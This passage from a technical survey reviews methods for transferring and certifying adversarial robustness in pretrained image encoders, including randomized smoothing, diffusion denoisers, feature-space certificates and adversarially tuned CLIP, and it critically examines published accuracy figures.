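Chen and colleagues replace each weight matrix W in the retrained layers with β · W/‖W‖, where β is at most 1, which should keep the layers from amplifying the small feature changes that reach them. With eight retrained blocks, this raised robust accuracy from 18.54% to 29.97% without lowering clean accuracy. During pretraining, their full method also penalizes the distance between the features of clean and attacked images. For transfer from CIFAR-100 to a set of German traffic signs, it raised robust accuracy from 30.25% to 47.34%. However, the provider has to know during pretraining how many layers the user will later retrain.

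In principle, norm limits would also let a user update a certificate with little computation, by multiplying a bound on the frozen layers by β for each retrained layer. The limits here aren't strict enough for that, because Chen and colleagues limit the norm of each convolution's flattened kernel matrix, which can be much smaller than the norm of the convolution itself. For instance, a 3-by-3 kernel with every entry equal to 1/3 has a flattened norm of 1 but triples the values of a uniform image. Batch normalisation can then rescale the output.

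Small gains in robust accuracy can also be illusory. When Shafahi and colleagues put a head with five hidden layers on an ordinary ImageNet encoder, its accuracy on CIFAR-100 under PGD rose from about zero to 6.61%. Under an attack with a different loss function, accuracy was 0.00%. The deeper head had only made the gradient less useful to PGD.

### Pretraining on a mixture of noise levels

Certified accuracy can survive fine-tuning of all the network's weights. In 2023, *Exploring Transferability for Randomized Smoothing* reported experiments with a ResNet-152 pretrained on ImageNet images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. The paper's "mixed" pretraining draws a noise level at random for each image from a set that includes zero, so the network trains on clean images and images with various amounts of noise.

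The certified accuracies below are for an ℓ2 radius of 0.25 and come from smoothing the whole pipeline, using 100,000 noisy copies of each image. All figures are percentages.

| Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Clean, whole network updated | Certified, whole network updated | Clean, features fixed | Certified, features fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 97.8 | 10.1 | 94.3 | 10.1 |
| Clean | Noise, σ = 0.25 | 77.6 | 69.4 | 23.8 | 16.5 |
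| Noise, σ = 0.25 | Clean | 94.4 | 21.6 | 84.8 | 65.9 |
| Noise, σ = 0.25 | Noise, σ = 0.25 | 83.1 | 72.6 | 77.9 | 72.6 |
| Mixed | Clean, one epoch | 96.6 | 65.9 | 94.7 | 65.3 |
| Mixed | Clean | 98.0 | 71.4 | 96.0 | 67.3 |

After pretraining at a single noise level, fine-tuning the whole network on clean data gives a certified accuracy of 21.6%, while freezing the features gives 65.9%. This matches the pattern for adversarially trained encoders. After mixed pretraining, fine-tuning the whole network does better than freezing the features on both measures.

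The researchers explain this by the difference between the two sets of training images. A network trained only on images with noise of σ = 0.25 has to change a lot to handle clean ones and loses its tolerance of noise as it does, while one already trained on clean images needs only small changes. The one-epoch result supports this explanation. Certified accuracy was 65.9% after one epoch of clean fine-tuning and 71.4% after the full 100, whereas it should have been higher after one epoch if fine-tuning steadily wore the robustness away. However, the researchers tried three learning rates for each model and reported the best outcome. A low rate changes the weights less, so it could explain some of the remaining robustness.

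The 98.0% is the network's accuracy on clean images without smoothing, while the 71.4% is for the smoothed classifier. The smoothed classifier is right on 85.5% of test images at radius zero, so a user who wants the guarantee gives up more than 12 points of accuracy.

The paper's headline result is a certified accuracy of 80.1% at the same radius. This is higher than the 71.4% from clean fine-tuning and the 77.6% from a run with mixed noise in both stages, so it presumably comes from a different training run. The benefit of noise during fine-tuning is clearer at larger radii. At radius 1.0, certified accuracy was 17.7% after clean fine-tuning and 23.8% with mixed noise in both stages.

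After mixed pretraining, the same weights work with smoothing at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. Fine-tuning them for one epoch on clean CIFAR-100 images gave 41.9% certified accuracy at radius 0.25, compared with 33.6% for a network trained from scratch on noisy images.

### The role of batch normalisation

All of these results depend on replacing the ResNet's batch normalisation. After mixed pretraining and clean fine-tuning, certified accuracy at radius 0.25 was 12.3% with batch normalisation and 71.4% with layer normalisation, while clean accuracy was about 98% with either.

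Batch normalisation computes its statistics over many images. Suppose a feature averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1 on clean images and 3 on noisy ones. In a batch with equal numbers of both, the standard deviation is √5, or 2.24, so the layer turns a clean value of 2 into 0.89. During clean fine-tuning, the standard deviation is 1 and the same value stays 2. The later layers then receive inputs more than twice as large and have to adapt. The researchers argue that this adaptation destroys the robustness. Layer normalisation computes its statistics within each image, so removing the noisy images from the batch doesn't change how it normalises the clean ones.

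Part of the loss could have a simpler cause at test time. After clean fine-tuning, the stored statistics describe clean images, but smoothing feeds the network noisy ones. A noisy value of 6, which the layer reduced to 2.7 in pretraining, now stays at 6. The paper reports no test of this, but if the mismatch explains most of the loss, re-estimating the statistics on noisy images before certification would recover much of the robustness without retraining.

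*Exploring Transferability for Randomized Smoothing* also disputes Shafahi and colleagues' advice to fix the features, and argues that replacing batch normalisation is enough. That claim is too strong, because the paper's own network with layer normalisation fell to 21.6% after pretraining at a single noise level. Shafahi and colleagues left the batch-normalisation parameters unchanged while updating all the other weights, and robust accuracy still fell to 0.61% with the negligible penalty. The 2023 experiments include no adversarially pretrained encoder, so they can't show whether adding clean images to adversarial pretraining would protect such an encoder in the same way.

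### Copying a certified classifier

A user who already has a certified classifier for the new task may later want a different architecture. Certified Robustness Transfer (CRT), from the 2022 paper *Accelerating Certified Robustness Training via Knowledge Transfer*, trains the new network without repeating the slow certified training, but it doesn't transfer robustness to another task. It adds the same noise to an image for both networks and trains the new network to bring its class probabilities closer to those of the existing classifier.

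A student that copies the teacher closely gets similar radii. If the teacher labels 90% of an image's noisy copies correctly and the student labels 85% correctly, the radii at σ = 0.25 are 0.32 and 0.26. The user still has to certify the student separately, because good agreement on training images doesn't guarantee agreement on a test image.

On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, a 110-layer teacher had an average certified radius (ACR) of 0.550 in ℓ2. Students with three other architectures reached between 0.554 and 0.564, and training all three took 11.7 hours instead of 96.2. On ImageNet at σ = 0.5, however, a ResNet-50 student only matched its smaller ResNet-18 teacher's ACR of 0.684, while a ResNet-50 trained directly with SmoothAdv reached 0.820.

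### Fine-tuning against attacks

The other option is to run adversarial training again on the new task. This is slow even if the user trains only the head, because computing the attacks takes most of the time. Zhao and Bagchi (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, fine-tuned a Swin transformer on Caltech-256, a collection of object photographs. Training the head took 0.71 hours with ordinary training and 11.98 hours with adversarial training. Training the whole network took 2.26 and 13.50 hours, respectively.

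They found that a robustly pretrained encoder can be fine-tuned with single-step FGSM, a faster attack than seven-step PGD. When a network trains from scratch, FGSM often leaves it with no resistance to stronger attacks, but this didn't happen when they fine-tuned the robust Swin encoder at 4/255 or 8/255. FGSM took a quarter of the time that PGD did, and its robust accuracy was lower by an average of 0.39 points at 4/255 and 1.39 points at 8/255. These figures use each run's best robust accuracy on the test set, which makes both methods look slightly better than they would in practice.

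How much of the encoder to update depends on the task. The table gives the percentage accuracy, first clean and then under ten-step PGD, of the Swin encoder fine-tuned with PGD at 8/255 in ℓ∞. Adapters are small trainable layers inserted into an otherwise frozen encoder.

| Downstream data | Head only | Adapters and head | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Dogs | 88.02 / 34.15 | 84.95 / 36.77 | 65.28 / 24.48 |
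| Caltech-256 | 85.76 / 53.43 | 83.18 / 57.78 | 76.33 / 50.24 |
| Oxford Flowers | 80.66 / 41.63 | 82.96 / 49.85 | 80.06 / 48.43 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.51 / 35.19 | 92.07 / 58.88 | 91.51 / 60.08 |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.15 / 24.75 | 75.09 / 36.90 | 72.35 / 36.17 |

Updating the whole network lowers robust accuracy by ten points on Stanford Dogs and raises it by 25 on CIFAR-10. The dog photographs come from ImageNet, so the encoder already had suitable features for them, while CIFAR-10's tiny images are very different from the encoder's pretraining data. Adapters are the safest choice here because they have the highest robust accuracy on four datasets and nearly the highest on CIFAR-10. However, they still change the encoder's output, so they invalidate an earlier bound, as a full update does.

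Part of the damage on Stanford Dogs seems to come from starting with a random head, whose early errors push the encoder's weights in unhelpful directions. Zhao and Bagchi also tried a procedure that Hua and colleagues proposed in 2024, which first trains the head against attacks and then updates all the weights. With it, robust accuracy rose from 24.48% to 36.56%.

Does a user who fine-tunes against attacks still need robust pretraining? In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned six ordinary encoders against attacks on five datasets. Training often failed when the attack size was constant. A Swin encoder fine-tuned to recognise aircraft models with attacks of size 4/255 in ℓ∞ learned almost nothing about the task for more than 30 of its 50 epochs and ended with 7.7% clean accuracy.

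Their remedy, epsilon-scheduling, starts with 12 epochs of clean images, raises the attack size steadily until epoch 37 and then holds it at the target. On the aircraft task, clean accuracy reached 73.8% and accuracy under attack rose from 4.8% to 32.0%. Switching abruptly from clean images to full-strength attacks usually made clean accuracy collapse without recovering.

Robust pretraining still helped. A robustly pretrained Swin encoder reached 74.0% clean and 56.5% robust accuracy on the aircraft task without any schedule. The schedule raised clean accuracy to 77.2% but lowered robust accuracy to 49.9%, presumably because the clean epochs erased some of the encoder's initial robustness. This agrees with Fan and colleagues' earlier finding that adversarial fine-tuning narrows the differences between pretraining methods, though a large difference remains here.

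Robust pretraining doesn't always give the best result. On a dataset of car models at 4/255, an ordinary ConvNeXt encoder reached 57.7% under attack with the schedule, and a robustly pretrained one reached 68.4% without it. A ConvNeXt from CLIP, pretrained on images and captions with no attacks, reached 74.1% with the schedule. Broad pretraining data can apparently matter more than robust pretraining. On the aircraft task, however, the robust encoder did better, reaching 62.0% compared with 50.7% for the CLIP encoder.

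A more recent study adds little to this comparison. In *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models*, John and Behmanush (2026) took three ImageNet encoders with no robust pretraining, fine-tuned them on clean images and attacked them at sizes from 0.001 to 0.5. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-50 had 92.4% clean accuracy and between 23.2% and 49.4% under PGD. Random noise left it with at most 51.2%, even at size 0.001, which is about a quarter of one step on the 0-to-255 scale. Noise that faint shouldn't lower accuracy that much, so the test may have processed the images differently from the training. An attack of size 0.5 can turn every image grey, so an accuracy of even 23.2% is a sign that the attack was weak.

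### Adapting without changing any weights

A transformer can also adapt to a new task through in-context learning, in which the user includes labelled examples in the input and the weights don't change. In October 2026, Kumano proved in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* that robustness can carry over to unseen tasks this way, for a simplified model and simplified data.

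Each task has two classes, and the points of each class form a Gaussian cloud. The clouds have the same shape in every task but are randomly rotated. The transformer receives N clean labelled points and one query, which an attacker may shift by a limited ℓ2 distance. It is pretrained on T such tasks with perturbed queries. Its attention layers are linear, so they omit the softmax used in ordinary transformers.

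The theorem compares the transformer with the best classifier anyone could build for the task with full knowledge of the clouds. With high probability,

error under attack − lowest possible error under attack ≤ C · (1/√T + 1/N),

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on T or N. As both numbers grow, the transformer approaches the best possible classifier on every task in the family, including new ones. The attacker's limit has to be smaller than the distance from the origin to a cloud's centre, and the transformer needs enough layers for the complexity of the clouds' shape.

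Standard pretraining leaves a gap that even unlimited data doesn't close, except for the simplest shapes. Suppose the class centres are (1, 0.1) and (-1, -0.1), and the variances are 1 for the first feature and 0.01 for the second. Without an attacker, the best weights are each mean divided by its variance, or (1, 10), which rely heavily on the small but precise second feature. This classifier mislabels 7.9% of points, but 98.6% if an attacker can move each point by 0.51. The best classifier against this attacker adds 1 to each variance before dividing, which gives weights of about (0.5, 0.1). It mislabels 15.4% of points without an attack and 30.9% with one.

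Like Nern and colleagues' bound on expected loss, the theorem limits an average over a whole task and does not certify any single query. The lowest possible error may also be large, as the 30.9% shows. Without a value for C, the theorem gives no numerical bound for a particular model.

A user could compute a radius for this model separately, because the transformer's output is a linear function of the query once the labelled examples are fixed. The distance formula for a linear head then gives the exact radius. This method depends on linear attention and doesn't apply to ordinary transformers.

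Kumano also tested six-layer transformers with ordinary softmax attention on two-class image tasks, with no overlap between the classes used for pretraining and testing. On Caltech-256, adversarial pretraining raised accuracy under attack from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%. On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy under attack rose from 27.6% to 52.8%. With two equally common classes, a classifier that always gives the same answer scores 50% under any attack, so 52.8% is barely better.

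## Can large pretrained encoders be certified without retraining them?

Large pretrained encoders can be certified without retraining, at least for small ℓ2 perturbations, if the user can run the encoder thousands of times per image. Bound propagation can't handle encoders with hundreds of millions of weights, so most methods use randomized smoothing. They freeze the encoder's weights and add small networks before or after it to keep its features stable under noise.

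### Removing the noise first

An ordinary encoder mislabels many of the noisy copies that smoothing produces, which keeps the certified radius small. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) runs each noisy copy through a denoising network before passing it to the pretrained classifier. The denoiser, encoder and head together count as one classifier, so the formula R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p) still applies. A poor denoiser lowers p and shrinks the radius, but the certificate remains valid.

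The 2020 method needed a custom-trained denoiser. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues used a public diffusion model instead. Diffusion models learn to recover a clean image x from

√α · x + √(1 − α) · noise,

where α gets smaller as the noise gets stronger. Smoothing produces x + σ · noise, so Carlini and colleagues multiply this by √α and choose the α for which (1 − α)/α = σ². For σ = 1, α is 0.5, and the image and the noise each get a weight of about 0.71. (The diffusion model uses pixel values from −1 to 1, which doubles all distances, so σ = 1 here means σ = 0.5 on the usual scale.)

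Carlini and colleagues take a diffusion model's first estimate of the clean image and skip the many small steps the model needs to generate a picture. Classifiers were more accurate on these one-step images than on multi-step ones, probably because the first step already has all the available information about the original, while each later step adds a little fresh noise.

The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet in per cent, as Carlini and colleagues compiled it. DRT is an ensemble trained for smoothing.

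| System | ℓ2 radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training with noise (2019) | 49.0 | 37.0 | 19.0 | 12.0 |
| Custom denoiser (2020) | 33.0 | 14.0 | – | – |
| DRT (2021) | 46.8 | 44.4 | 30.4 | 23.4 |
| Diffusion denoiser (2022) | 71.1 | 54.3 | 29.5 | 13.1 |

The diffusion denoiser has 552 million parameters, and the classifier behind it has 305 million. That classifier had extra training data and is right on 88.6% of clean images, so the result isn't due to the denoiser alone. With a smaller classifier, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 dropped to 61.0%.

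Retraining adds little. Carlini and colleagues raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5 from 63.0% to 65.5% by fine-tuning the classifier. But the denoiser has to suit the images, so a user with X-rays would probably need a diffusion model trained on X-rays.

At large radii the method falls behind, and Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, give a simple reason. The denoised image equals

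x + σ · (true noise − estimated noise),

so σ multiplies every error in the estimate. An error of 0.1 in the estimated noise shifts a pixel value by about 6 steps of 1/255 at σ = 0.25 and by about 25 steps at σ = 1. The classifier then receives images unlike any it trained on. Hedayatnia and colleagues search for the noise that does the most damage after denoising and train the classifier on the results. They report record certified accuracy on ImageNet, but their method changes the classifier's weights.

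Among methods that don't change the classifier, DensePure, which repeats the denoising process and takes a vote, has the highest published figures here. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) lists it at 67.0% for radius 1.0 and 42.2% for radius 2.0. Lei, Berner and colleagues got 38.4% and 18.4% when they reran it with their smaller classifier. Switching to the smaller classifier lowered the one-step denoiser's figure at radius 1.0 by 13 points and DensePure's by almost 29, so something else in the two set-ups probably differed.

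Repeated denoising also adds randomness. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) reports that increasing DensePure's votes from one to five raised its certified accuracy but lowered its clean accuracy, because voting concentrates the predictions on the most likely class. Diffusion denoising is still the usual starting point for new work, including *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025).

### RUSH has no certificates

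*RUSH* (Pang, Liu and Zhou, 2022) omits the denoiser. It pretrains a ResNet-18 with SimCLR, adds random noise between −0.3 and 0.3 to every pixel value, and classifies each image by a vote over a linear head's predictions on 64 noisy copies. The method uses randomized smoothing, but its main results are accuracies under attack and include no certified radii.

The most relevant version uses an encoder pretrained without noise and adds noise only when training the head and when classifying. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under ℓ∞ PGD attacks of size 8/255 from 0.0% to 67.8%, while clean accuracy fell from 92.6% to 87.2%. Adding noise during pretraining as well raised accuracy under attack to about 77.5%.

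Those numbers overstate RUSH's robustness. The full method scored 79.5% under Auto-Attack, higher than under PGD, even though Auto-Attack should be the stronger test. More PGD steps also raised its accuracy slightly. Adversarial images made for a different network, ACL, reduced its accuracy to 62.3%. An attacker with full access to RUSH could use those same images, so its real robust accuracy is at most 62.3%.

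With this noise, vote counts alone can't certify an encoder at this perturbation size. The noisy copies of an image fill a cube with sides of length 0.6 in 3,072 dimensions. If an attacker shifts every value by 8/255 (about 0.031), the fraction of volume that the old and new cubes share is (1 − 0.031/0.6)^3072, or less than 10⁻⁷⁰. The votes on the original image therefore give practically no information about the votes on the attacked one. Gaussian noise does give useful ℓ2 certificates for a plain contrastive encoder, as the earlier results for MoCo showed.

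### A certificate for the feature vector

*Feature-Space Smoothing* (Xia et al.) certifies the direction of the feature vector, which many heads could use, whereas ordinary smoothing certifies one label from one head.

They scale every feature vector to length 1 and define the smoothed encoder as the average feature over noisy copies:

f̂(x) = average of f(x + noise).

Next they measure how much noise disturbs the features of the original encoder. The score S is

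S = ½ · (1 + average cosine similarity between f(x + noise) and f(x)).

It runs from 0 to 1 and plays the part that the top class's probability plays in ordinary smoothing. An attacker who moves the image by δ can lower Φ⁻¹(S) by at most ‖δ‖2/σ. Turning the score back into a similarity gives the theorem:

similarity of f̂(x + δ) and f(x) ≥ 2 · Φ( Φ⁻¹(S) − ‖δ‖2/σ ) − 1.

The theorem requires the right-hand side to be positive. An average of unit vectors is usually shorter than 1, and rescaling it to length 1 raises a positive similarity but lowers a negative one.

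Suppose σ is 0.5 and the noisy features have an average similarity of 0.9 to the clean one. Then S is 0.95 and Φ⁻¹(S) is 1.645. After a perturbation of length 0.25, the similarity is at least 0.75, and after one of length 0.5, it is at least 0.48. Xia and colleagues define the certified radius as the length at which this bound falls to 0.5, which is about 0.485 here.

Ordinary encoders score poorly because noise disturbs their features, so Xia and colleagues add two modules. A denoiser with about 10 million parameters cleans the image before the encoder, and a small network called the mapper corrects the features afterwards. Training the modules needs no labels and doesn't change the encoder. Without the modules, the average certified radius at σ = 0.5 was 0.101 for CLIP, 0.134 for SigLIP 2 and 0.009 for EVA-CLIP, the three image-text encoders. With them, it rose to 0.455, 0.514 and 0.363.

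These radii appear to lack the safety margin that ordinary smoothing includes. Xia and colleagues estimate S from 10,000 noisy copies and describe a lower confidence bound only for the ordinary smoothing they compare against. In the example above, a simple bound with 99.9% confidence would lower S by about 0.019 and the radius from 0.485 to about 0.41. A more careful bound would reduce both by less.

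### From a similar feature to the same label

A similarity of 0.5 means that the feature vector may have turned by 60 degrees, which can easily change a label. A cosine-based head gives each class a vector of length 1 and picks the class whose vector is most similar to the feature. For the top class y and a rival k, the similarity that protects the label is

γ = √( 1 − (a_y − a_k)² / (2(1 − ρ)) ),

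where a_y and a_k are the image's similarities to the two class vectors, and ρ is the similarity between those vectors. Geometrically, γ is the similarity between the clean feature and the nearest direction at which the two classes tie. The certified radius for the label uses the largest γ among all rivals:

R = σ · ( Φ⁻¹(S) − Φ⁻¹((1 + γ)/2) ).

If the two class vectors are perpendicular and the image's similarities to them are 0.9 and 0.1, γ is 0.82. With S = 0.95 and σ = 0.5 as before, the label is safe against perturbations of length up to about 0.145, less than a third of the radius for similarity 0.5.

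Xia and colleagues computed label certificates for 2,500 ImageNet images from only 50 classes. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent at σ = 0.5. Every row includes the added modules.

| Encoder | Certificate | ℓ2 radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Average radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Feature-space | 86.7 | 79.0 | 72.6 | 50.0 | 0.82 |
| CLIP | Ordinary smoothing | 86.8 | 79.0 | 73.3 | 53.0 | 0.83 |
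| SigLIP 2 | Feature-space | 91.3 | 85.6 | 81.3 | 64.0 | 1.14 |
| SigLIP 2 | Ordinary smoothing | 91.3 | 86.2 | 80.9 | 67.6 | 1.23 |
| EVA-CLIP | Feature-space | 86.4 | 76.3 | 71.3 | 57.3 | 0.91 |
| EVA-CLIP | Ordinary smoothing | 86.4 | 76.6 | 71.0 | 54.5 | 0.83 |

The two certificates are about equally good. SigLIP 2's 81.3% at radius 0.5 is higher than Carlini and colleagues' 71.1%, but their result was on a harder task, with 1,000 classes to distinguish.

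The average label radii are larger than the average feature radii. Comfortable margins between the classes, the reason Xia and colleagues give, can't fully explain this. Since γ is never below zero, a label radius can exceed the radius for similarity 0.5 by at most 0.674σ. This limits SigLIP 2's average label radius to about 0.85, but the average in the table is 1.14. Presumably Xia and colleagues smoothed the head's output vector, which noise disturbs less than the encoder's feature. If so, the certificates apply to the encoder with that particular head, and a new head would need a new score.

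Their other experiment tests the encoder's own features by matching photographs from the COCO dataset to captions, with no trained head. At σ = 0.25, SigLIP 2 ranked a correct caption first for 67.7% of clean images, but certified accuracy was 27.3% at radius 0.125 and 20.6% at 0.25. Captions are often nearly alike. If an image has similarities of 0.30 and 0.27 to two captions whose similarity to each other is 0.8, γ is 0.999, and almost any movement of the feature could swap their ranking.

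Certified accuracy was still 16.0% at radius 0.5. This is hard to explain, because no ImageNet image had a certified similarity of even 0.5 at the same noise level and radius, and captions should require a much higher similarity.

### Adversarially tuned CLIP encoders

The main empirical alternative is to fine-tune CLIP against attacks once and reuse the resulting encoder. TeCoA, introduced by Mao, Geng and colleagues in 2023, trains CLIP to match attacked images to the text of their correct class. FARE, introduced by Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues in 2024, needs no labels. It trains the encoder to produce the same features for an attacked image as the original CLIP produced for the clean one, so existing heads should still work. Both methods need only one pass per image at inference, but neither gives a certificate.

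Xia and colleagues put these encoders into LLaVA-1.5-7B, a language model that takes images as input, and asked it to classify 500 ImageNet images from ten classes. They tested three attacks designed to produce a chosen wrong answer, with ℓ∞ changes of up to 16/255. The figures are percentages of correct answers. The smoothed versions average over eight noisy copies of each image and include the added modules.

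| Encoder | Clean | M-Attack | AttackVLM | FOA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.4 | 8.2 | 6.0 | 3.8 |
| TeCoA | 88.2 | 67.4 | 33.6 | 29.0 |
| FARE | 93.4 | 55.4 | 25.8 | 24.8 |
| Original, smoothed | 92.4 | 84.8 | 87.0 | 87.2 |
| TeCoA, smoothed | 88.2 | 70.6 | 56.4 | 58.8 |
| FARE, smoothed | 93.4 | 75.6 | 68.0 | 66.2 |

The smoothed original encoder looks far better than either adversarially tuned encoder, but the comparison favours it. The public FARE encoders were trained against changes of at most 4/255, a quarter of the size used here. Xia and colleagues also ran the attacks in their original configurations. These attacks had access to the added modules, but a strong attack on a smoothed model would also average its gradients over many noisy copies of the input, and they don't describe doing this.

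Another of their tests suggests that the attacks were too weak. They attacked the smoothed CLIP classifier with ℓ2 perturbations of up to 16, and its accuracy stayed at about 86%, the same as with almost no perturbation. They designed that attack to change the features rather than the label.

The certificates don't settle the question either, because changing every value in a 224 by 224 pixel image by 16/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of about 24, more than 50 times CLIP's average certified radius.

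At 32/255, the smoothed original fell to 35.2% under FOA, while smoothed FARE kept 48.4%. So adversarial tuning and smoothing can work together, at least against this attack.

The experiment also shows that cosine similarity means little when comparing different encoders. Under FOA, the average similarity between attacked and clean features was 0.626 for TeCoA and 0.600 for the smoothed original encoder. But LLaVA was right on 29.0% of images with TeCoA and 87.2% with the smoothed original.

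### Fitting a Gaussian cloud to each class

Emmanouilidis and colleagues build on FARE and avoid smoothing. They freeze the encoder and use labels to train a few extra layers so that the features of each class form a roughly Gaussian cloud. Their head, ELLIPS, uses quadratic discriminant analysis, a standard method that fits a mean and a covariance to each cloud and assigns an image to the cloud it fits best.

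The head has a closed-form radius in feature space:

R_F = m / ( √(c² + κ · m) + c ).

The margin m is the top class's score minus the runner-up's. The constant c measures how fast that margin can shrink, and κ corrects for differences in shape between clouds. If all clouds have the same shape, κ is zero and R_F is m/(2c). For two round clouds of unit variance with centres 4 apart, a feature at one centre has m = 16 and c = 4, so R_F is 2, half the distance between the centres.

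This radius follows from the head's formula alone, so it's valid even if the data aren't Gaussian. The Gaussian assumption matters for a separate theorem about certified accuracy over the whole distribution. If the real features differ from the fitted Gaussians by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of ε, that accuracy can drop by at most √(ε/2), so a divergence of 0.02 could lower it by ten percentage points. The features of every class passed a statistical test for normality, but that doesn't bound ε.

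To convert R_F into a radius around the image, Emmanouilidis and colleagues divide it by the encoder's local Lipschitz constant. This step is the weak point because they only estimate the constant, using a method called CLEVER that samples gradients at random points near the image and extrapolates to the largest. If the estimate is 5 but the true value is 10, the reported radius for the example above is 0.4 instead of 0.2. A proof needs an upper bound on the constant, so the accuracies that the paper calls certified are estimates.

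On CIFAR-10, these were 84.5%, 78.2% and 40.5% at ℓ2 radii of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, with 90.1% clean accuracy. On ImageNet, they were 45.7% at radius 1.0, below the 54.3% that Carlini and colleagues actually certified, and 31.1% at radius 2.0.

### An autoencoder in front of a frozen model

Liu and colleagues train a small autoencoder that compresses and reconstructs each image before it goes into a frozen vision transformer. An adversarial contrastive loss pulls the compressed versions of clean and attacked images together. This training takes little compute because it doesn't involve the large model.

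Their theorem says that an attack raises the expected classification loss by at most

M_C · √( 2 − 2τ · (ln(M + 1) − L_con) ).

L_con is the adversarial contrastive loss, τ is its temperature and M is the number of other images in the comparison. M_C is the largest rate at which the classification loss can change as the compressed image changes. With τ = 0.5, M = 255 and L_con = 3.8, the square root is about 0.5, so the bound is about 0.5 if M_C is 1 and about 50 if M_C is 100.

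Liu and colleagues assume that M_C exists but never compute it. In their system, the compressed image passes through the decoder, the whole vision transformer and the head to produce a label, so M_C has to cover all three. Bounding such a network is the same problem that makes a frozen large model hard to certify. L_con is also a problem, because an attack gives only a lower bound on it. Even with both numbers, the theorem would only bound an average loss and would not give a radius for any particular image.

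The measured robustness may also be overstated. On CIFAR-10, with ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255, the autoencoder raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 1.2% to 40.3% but lowered clean accuracy from 91.6% to 79.3%. Accuracy under Auto-Attack was 66.1%. Auto-Attack should lower accuracy more than PGD does, so it evidently didn't work properly here, and 40.3% is the more reliable figure. Going from 10 to 20 PGD steps lowered accuracy by almost eight points, so a longer attack might lower it further.

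### When the attacker changes the training examples

Someone who adapts CLIP to a new task may have only a handful of labelled images, perhaps collected from the internet. Lai, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models*, certify predictions against an attacker who replaces some of these examples. They assume the test image is clean, so their method, LeFCert, solves a different problem from the other methods here.

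LeFCert compares a test image's features with those of each class's examples and discards the largest and smallest distances before averaging. Suppose the distances to five examples are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. Without the two extremes, the average is 0.33. An attacker who replaces one example with anything can only move that average to between 0.27 and 0.40. If every other class stays more than 0.40 away, the label can't change. The score also includes the similarity between the image and the class name's text features, which the attacker can't change.

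With three poisoned examples, LeFCert had 92% certified accuracy on Tiered-ImageNet, a few-shot benchmark, while the earlier method FCert had 70%. These certificates are deterministic and hold no matter how much the attacker changes each poisoned example.

Lai and colleagues reached 48% with seven poisoned examples by assuming each change has a bounded ℓ2 norm. That version smooths the encoder and puts a diffusion denoiser in front of it, much as Carlini and colleagues do, but it still protects only the examples.

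### Cost, and which heads each certificate covers

| Method | What the proof covers | Heads | Work to certify one test image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion denoiser | ℓ2 changes to the test image | Any head that returns a label | 10,000 or more passes through denoiser and encoder |
| Feature-space smoothing | ℓ2 changes to the test image | Cosine-based heads | 10,000 passes through encoder and added modules |
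| Gaussian clouds | Nothing until someone bounds the Lipschitz constant | Its own quadratic head | About 2.7 minutes, including the estimate |
| Robust autoencoder | No individual image | None | No certificate to compute |
| LeFCert | Replaced training examples | Its own few-shot head | About 0.2 seconds |

Emmanouilidis and colleagues timed several methods on ImageNet. DensePure took 36.5 minutes per image, the one-step diffusion denoiser 25.6, plain smoothing 3.0 and their own method 2.7. Lei, Berner and colleagues timed the one-step denoiser at under four minutes, using 10,000 noisy copies and a smaller classifier, so times from different studies are hard to compare. LipNeXt needs a single pass, but its developers had to build the Lipschitz limit into every layer.

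Feature-space smoothing takes much less compute to use than to certify. LLaVA took 0.89 seconds per image with eight noisy copies, compared with 0.53 seconds with one. But the theorem applies to the exact average over all possible noise, and an average of eight copies can be far from it. A user who wants the guarantee in operation has to run many more copies.

The guarantee applies only to cosine-based heads, so it doesn't cover LLaVA's own answers, because no formula connects a similarity bound to the text a language model writes. Ordinary smoothing with a denoiser is more flexible. *Beyond Classification* (2025) tests it with frozen vision models and heads for tasks other than classification, though the standard certified radius applies only if the output is a single label.

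Several heads can also share the encoder's computation in ordinary smoothing. A frozen encoder gives the same features for a noisy copy whichever head follows, so the user can store 10,000 feature vectors per image and run each small head on them. Certifying ten heads then takes little more time than certifying one. Storing the vectors takes about 20 megabytes per image if each has 1,024 values at two bytes each, whereas feature-space smoothing would need to store only the clean feature vector and the score S.
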